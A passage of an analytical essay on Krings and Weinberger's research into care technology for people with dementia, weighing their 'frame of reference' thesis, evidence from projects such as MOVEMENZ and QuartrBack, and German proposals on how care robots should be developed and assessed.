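In the project's report, *Mobiles, selbstbestimmtes Leben von Menschen mit Demenz im Quartier* (Weinberger, Krings and colleagues, 2018), nursing experts add that the user must be able to understand the signals and act on them. That would exclude many residents, most of whom were in the middle or late stages of dementia. The experts also list simpler ways to get residents moving: meals on a table they have to walk to, small seats along the corridor, and care assistants trained to walk with them.

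This example fits the thesis, but not the paper's explanation that people reject advanced devices for serving several purposes. Residents also carried things on their ordinary rollators and sat on them, and nobody doubted that these were assistants. The resident chooses when to sit down or what to carry, but with the sensor rollator, a therapist chooses the correct posture and carers use the step count. The sensor rollator can therefore serve several people, who may want different things from it.

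Another design from the project supports the thesis more directly. Developers proposed wheelchairs that follow one another in a convoy, so that one carer could take out several people. The carers were sceptical about using them indoors. The lifts were too small, and residents often moved their wheelchairs with their feet or stood up. A self-driving chair would prevent these movements or make them dangerous. Outdoors, where residents sat strapped in with their feet on footrests, the carers thought the same chairs would be very useful, because one carer could accompany three to five people. The proposed machine and its users were the same in both places, but the setting and the activity differed.

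### How much the evidence can support

All of this evidence comes from one home and a small number of people. The home's managers chose the six residents, and Krings and Weinberger acknowledge that they learned little from the interviews about what people with dementia expect of technology. The home was at least typical of its operator's homes in the age of its residents. Their median year of birth was 1928, compared with 1927 across a sample of 3,226 residents of the operator's homes.

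The way the hypothesis arose is a greater weakness. The team had gathered the data to study mobility, and Krings developed the idea of a frame of reference only towards the end of that work. Krings and Weinberger then examined the idea using the same data. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but they could not independently test a hypothesis on the data it came from. A proper test would need other homes and a possible finding that would count against the hypothesis, such as a device that reliably helped people although nobody had settled what it was for.

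Nobody in MOVEMENZ tried out an advanced robot, either. The carers discussed the sensor rollator and the convoy only as ideas and sketches, so their openness to robots, like their reservations, is weak evidence of how they would react to one at work.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

The thesis that assistance needs a user and an activity may seem trivial, because to assist is always to assist someone with something. No interview could refute it, and in that sense it is about the meaning of a word. Krings and Weinberger present it as a hypothesis and then report that it holds, which makes it look more like a discovery than it is.

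The thesis still rules out some common claims. A manufacturer cannot show that a robot is assistive by listing its abilities, such as gripping, driving or recognising faces. A successful trial in one home does not show that the robot will assist people in another with narrower corridors and fewer staff. Saving carers time does not make a device an assistant to residents unless the carers spend some of that time with residents. Krings and Weinberger found that residents would often benefit from technology in the home only in this indirect way.

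A developer could reply that every serious project team specifies its users and tasks before building anything. Robodoc and the robot that could not open the fridge both had precisely defined tasks. Krings and Weinberger would answer that developers must define the frame of reference together with the people in the care setting. This demand is stronger and more useful than the bare thesis, but it does not follow from the meaning of "assist", since a device that an engineer designed alone may still help.

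People also find it hard to ask for something they have never seen. The relatives in MOVEMENZ struggled to imagine new aids until the moderators suggested satellite tracking, and Krings and Weinberger concede that nobody can clearly assign a use to technology that does not yet exist. When the carers assessed the developers' 19 ideas, some of those they valued most were already on the market, but the staff had not heard of them. Showing them existing products might have met those needs sooner than a research project.

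Another objection is the cost of investigating the frame of reference for every care setting, as Krings and Weinberger want. They accept that this would probably reduce the variety of applications. MOVEMENZ took two years to specify three devices and built none of them, and few manufacturers could afford to repeat that for each nursing home.

The thesis limits when someone may call a device an assistant, but leaves open how the device is developed. A firm could build a general-purpose robot first and look for uses afterwards. Before advertising it as an assistant, though, the firm would have to find a resident or carer whom the robot helps with a particular task, and check again in the next home.

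## How does Krings think care technology should be developed and assessed?

Krings's early proposals rely mainly on research into people's needs before a device exists. In her later proposals, people also keep changing the device while they use it.

### Research that starts from need

The 2012 study ends with five proposals for research, which Krings and colleagues meant to build on one another:

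- Needs and fears: interviews and observation to find out what people in care need in order to feel well, what autonomy means to them, and why they do not want to be a burden.
- Care work: how robots would change jobs, training and workloads in nursing homes and private households, and how to avoid unwanted effects such as labour substitution.
- Public debate: how the media, nursing scholars, care associations and insurers argue about technology and old age.
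- Good care arrangements: focus groups in which old people, carers, developers and lawyers discuss how to combine technology with, for example, help from friends or housing for several generations.
- Artificial companions: an assessment of machines that simulate feelings and present themselves as partners to their users.

Krings and colleagues expressly accept that companion machines may turn out to be unacceptable in care and undeserving of public funding. Their standard for judging these machines is that technology must not contribute to the social exclusion of old people and should help them take part in social life. They thought the matter urgent because companion machines are technically simpler than robots that fetch and carry, and so closer to everyday use. Fifteen German nursing homes were already trying out Paro, a robot seal, in early 2012.

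The research on needs does not fully follow its underlying principle. One of its guiding questions is what a care environment with service robots would look like if it met people's personal needs, which assumes that robots will be used. The research on care arrangements is more open because it also includes questions about social alternatives.

In the 2019 lecture, Krings calls for an analysis of needs before anyone commits to a technology, and for trials in practice that examine a device's effects on care as well as its reliability. Both demands closely resemble a list in TAB's *Robotics in the Care Sector* (2018), a summary of a report by the office that advises the German parliament on technology. Krings, who cites the TAB report elsewhere in the lecture, adds that decisions should be reversible after a trial. Krings also asks how people want to care and be cared for, and suggests new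 local forms of housing and care, such as farms.

Christoph Kehl, who wrote the full TAB report, sees a difficulty in starting from need. In *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* (2018), he points out that needs are facts about people, and that nobody can derive what ought to happen from them. For example, a survey may show that a daughter needs reassurance when her mother goes out, without establishing whether this justifies tracking the mother. Economists also often measure need by what people will pay for, so "need-oriented" development can easily become development for the market.

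### Care as repair and adjustment

In their 2025 article, Krings and Weinberger turn to the ethics of care for the values that a survey of needs cannot supply. They take their definition of care from the political scientists Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto, who include everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that they can live in it as well as possible. That world includes bodies, selves and surroundings, so charging a hearing aid and sitting with someone who is frightened both count as care. Krings and Weinberger concede that the definition may seem too broad, but they like that it brings human relationships and material things together.

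The second idea comes from the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol, who studied medical practice. Mol and her colleagues use the word "tinkering" for the way people keep adapting a tool to the situation and the situation to the tool. They argue that whether a technology works depends on this tinkering. They also think general principles seldom help much in daily care, where people have to work out local solutions to particular problems.

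Technology assessment (TA), Krings and Weinberger's own field, has long dealt with precaution, sustainability and the interests of different social groups. They regard all of these as forms of care, but think TA has not done enough, because the projects they examine still put technology first and often overlook the people and places it is meant for. They draw on their own projects, so this is partly self-criticism.

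Their alternative is "care-sensitive" technology assessment. It rests on reciprocity, meaning that a device should support care and the experience of carers and residents should in turn change the device. Adjustment and evaluation would continue as people's health and the institution change. This usefully extends their earlier idea of a frame of reference, because a description of the user and the activity can be out of date within months when the user has dementia.

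### The evidence from four projects

The best documented example is QuartrBack, which the federal research ministry funded for three years. According to KIT (2015), the partners included the care provider Evangelische Heimstiftung, ITAS and a computer science research centre. They wanted people with dementia to be able to move freely around their neighbourhood. ITAS's project description, *QuartrBack*, describes a planned "emergency chain" in which a new device would locate the person, a service centre would assess possible emergencies and choose a response, and a network of relatives, care workers and volunteers would help. According to Land der Ideen's *QuartrBack*, the user could press a button after a fall, and the system would also react if a walk took longer than usual.

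The project won a national prize in 2018, when a jury chose it from almost 1,500 entries as one of 100 outstanding projects on social cohesion (Evangelische Heimstiftung, *Staatssekretärin Katrin Schütz empfängt „QuartrBack“ als „Ausgezeichneter Ort“ 2018*, 2018). But Krings and Weinberger report that users often found the tracker overwhelming, and that nearly all those with dementia eventually forgot how to use it or that it existed.

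The alarm for overdue walks goes off automatically, so it should still protect someone who forgets to press a button. But as the Deutsche Alzheimer Gesellschaft (2014) explains, satellite tracking works only if the person carries a transmitter, so this design doesn't protect someone who leaves the device at home.

The criticism that projects put technology first applies fairly well to QuartrBack. Its plan already specified a new locating device, and ITAS was to collect and reconcile people's expectations of the technology within the project. The criticism applies less well to MOVEMENZ, whose team studied residents' needs before choosing any device.

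Krings and Weinberger give several other examples:

- A humanoid robot bumped into a threshold in a dining area or was blocked by a pillar in a common room. They do not name the project, but the robotics project JuBot (2021–2026) is the likeliest source, since MOVEMENZ tried out no robots and QuartrBack developed a tracker.
- Automated medication dispensers in care homes imposed fixed times that did not suit residents' own daily rhythms.
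- Residents left their rollators parked and held on to handrails, chairs or material trolleys instead. In some cases there was no room to park a rollator at the dining table.
- Carers and volunteers expected that charging, updates, repairs and data protection would take up a lot of time, and could not see where it would come from.

These illustrations are plausible, but Krings and Weinberger do not report how many people used the tracker, how long they kept it, or how often the robot got stuck. They say only that the dispensers could confuse residents, and the carers predicted extra work but did not measure it. By contrast, Koehler's (2026) dissertation on what people want from digital aids reports a sample of 26 people with dementia, 11 relatives and 20 other stakeholders. The 2025 article can show that such failures happen, but not how common they are or whether care-sensitive TA would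 have prevented them.

### A tracker adapted to one resident

Suppose a nursing-home resident with early dementia walks to the park every morning and is usually back within forty minutes. The home gives her a tracker on a cord, but most days she leaves it on her bedside table. Her daughter sews a pocket for it into her coat. This works until May, when she stops wearing the coat, so a carer fixes the tracker to her wheeled walker. The service centre raises an alarm after fifty minutes, but she often sits on a bench and talks to a neighbour, so it extends the limit to ninety minutes on dry days.

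The home has to adapt too. The night carer charges the tracker, and a kiosk owner near the park agrees to ring if the resident looks lost. A year later the resident can no longer go out alone, and the home returns the device.

If charging and checking one resident's tracker takes five minutes a night, that is about thirty hours a year. An insurer might pay for the device, but unless someone also pays for those hours, the night carer must take them from other residents. The daughter and the kiosk owner are unpaid. Adjusting a tracker counts as care work under Krings and Weinberger's broad definition, but they do not say who should pay for tinkering. They do quote two researchers who argue that whether care is paid or unpaid depends partly on political choices.

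The carers' worry about time is therefore also an objection to the proposal, since continual adjustment takes time they said they did not have. Krings and Weinberger could reply that carers already have to work around badly designed devices, and that developers could take over some of this work. But a project such as QuartrBack is funded for three years, and the developers may not be there afterwards to change the settings.

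The pocket in the coat also raises an ethical problem. The resident may have left the tracker on the table because she forgot it, or because she did not want anyone to follow her. In the second case, her daughter's solution overrides her refusal. Preferring local solutions to principles gives the resident little protection, because everyone involved may believe they are just making the device work better.

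### How much room should robots have?

Three other German proposals share Krings's view that human contact is central to care, but give robots a larger place. TAB's is the closest to hers. TAB wants developers to start with people's needs and calls for a public debate that also considers other responses to an ageing population. Kehl cites the 2012 study for the view that technical feasibility has driven development too strongly, and supports this by comparing Paro with robot vacuum cleaners. The two are roughly equally complex, but the vacuum cleaners sell in the millions while only about 50 German homes used Paro in 2018, so technical difficulty alone can hardly explain the difference. TAB's agreement with Krings is not independent confirmation, because ITAS has run TAB since 1990.

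Krings and TAB differ over funding. TAB regrets that Germany, unlike Japan and the United States, has no comprehensive strategy for service robots, and it wants pioneering institutions to test promising devices early. By Krings's standards, though, a strategy for robots would be technology push. TAB argues for public money because need-based development is slow and its outcome uncertain. Kehl adds that private firms are seldom willing to invest much at that stage.

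The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) supports robots as an addition to human care, on several conditions. A robot must not become standard without sufficient evidence that it improves the quality of care, and paying for robots must not lead to cuts elsewhere in care. The Council agrees with Krings that practical tasks such as washing and feeding are hard to separate from the relationship between carer and resident, and that carers must keep adapting to changing situations.

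The demand for evidence fills a gap in the 2025 article, but it is hard to combine with tinkering. Two residents who start with the same tracker may have quite different arrangements a few months later, so it is unclear what a trial would be testing. Researchers could still compare homes that receive trackers and paid time to adjust them with homes that receive neither. The Council also favours technology more than Krings does. It thinks care homes may have to offer some form of robotic help if research shows that such help is part of basic good care.

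The Council also wants care guidelines to name areas that should remain free of robots because machines might get in the way of human encounters. Such a ban could protect residents from a manager who wants to save money, but it could also deny them a choice. The Council cites a representative survey in which half of respondents approved of a hypothetical, technically mature robot helping people go to the toilet. The survey covered the general public, not just people who need such help, but its result fits the Japanese reports of old people who readily accept automatic toilets.

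*READY?*, a questionnaire for care homes, home-care services and hospitals, leaves such decisions to each institution. It describes a four-hour workshop in which six to twelve people, including managers, carers, technicians and representatives of residents and relatives, agree on answers about care, ethics, law, technology, costs and the institution itself. Lienenbrink and Behrens wrote it with colleagues including Manfred Hülsken-Giesler, who wrote the 2015 introduction with Krings, and Sibylle Meyer, whose acceptance research Krings and colleagues had criticised.

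The workshop puts into practice Krings's demand that everyone in a care setting have a say. It can also be repeated, which suits the idea of continual evaluation. But it begins with videos of robots and the question of what an institution would need in order to use them, whereas Krings would begin with what residents lack.

Lienenbrink and colleagues tested the questionnaire in four institutions in 2023. Of 32 people surveyed, 28 agreed at least somewhat that the workshop was of significant benefit, but 13 found the questions hard to understand. With up to eight questions in each of six categories, participants may have only five minutes for each. The test shows that people valued the discussion, but it does not show that the discussion led to better decisions about robots, because none of the institutions used robots for care at the time.

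### When should a project stop?

Mol and colleagues call tinkering endless, and Krings and Weinberger give no rule for ending it. A team whose robot gets stuck at a threshold can build a ramp, improve the sensors and then move the furniture. Each step is a reasonable adjustment, but the team may never ask whether a carer could do the task more easily. In 2019, Krings did ask for decisions to be reversible, but someone still has to recognise when to reverse one.

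Waiting for more information does not solve this problem, because of a well-known dilemma in technology assessment that Kehl describes. Early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to judge it, and by the time they know more, they can hardly change its development. Tinkering can correct a device in use, but a care home that has already bought the robots and rearranged its shifts around them may find it hard to go back.

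The other proposals provide parts of a stopping rule. TAB suggests giving people who receive care a veto, so that welfare law does not favour technical help over human help. The German Ethics Council wants care homes to make sure that the person's care still justifies using the robot. In READY?, participants can give a red answer, which means that robots cannot be used as far as that question is concerned.

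However, a red answer does not bind the institution. Lienenbrink and colleagues chart the results, giving one point for each green answer, half a point for each yellow and none for red. A home with seven green answers and one red in the ethics category would score almost 88 per cent, even if the red answer meant that residents could not refuse the robot. One hospital participant worried that decision-makers could easily interpret such simple answers to suit themselves.

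For the resident with the tracker, the home could settle the conditions before the trial starts. The resident, her daughter and a carer might agree that the tracker is there to let her walk alone, that they will review it after three months, and that the home will take it away if she leaves it behind on most walks. She could also end the trial at any time by saying she does not want the tracker. When she can no longer say so clearly, the carers would have to judge from what she does, and taking the tracker off every morning might well mean that she refuses it.
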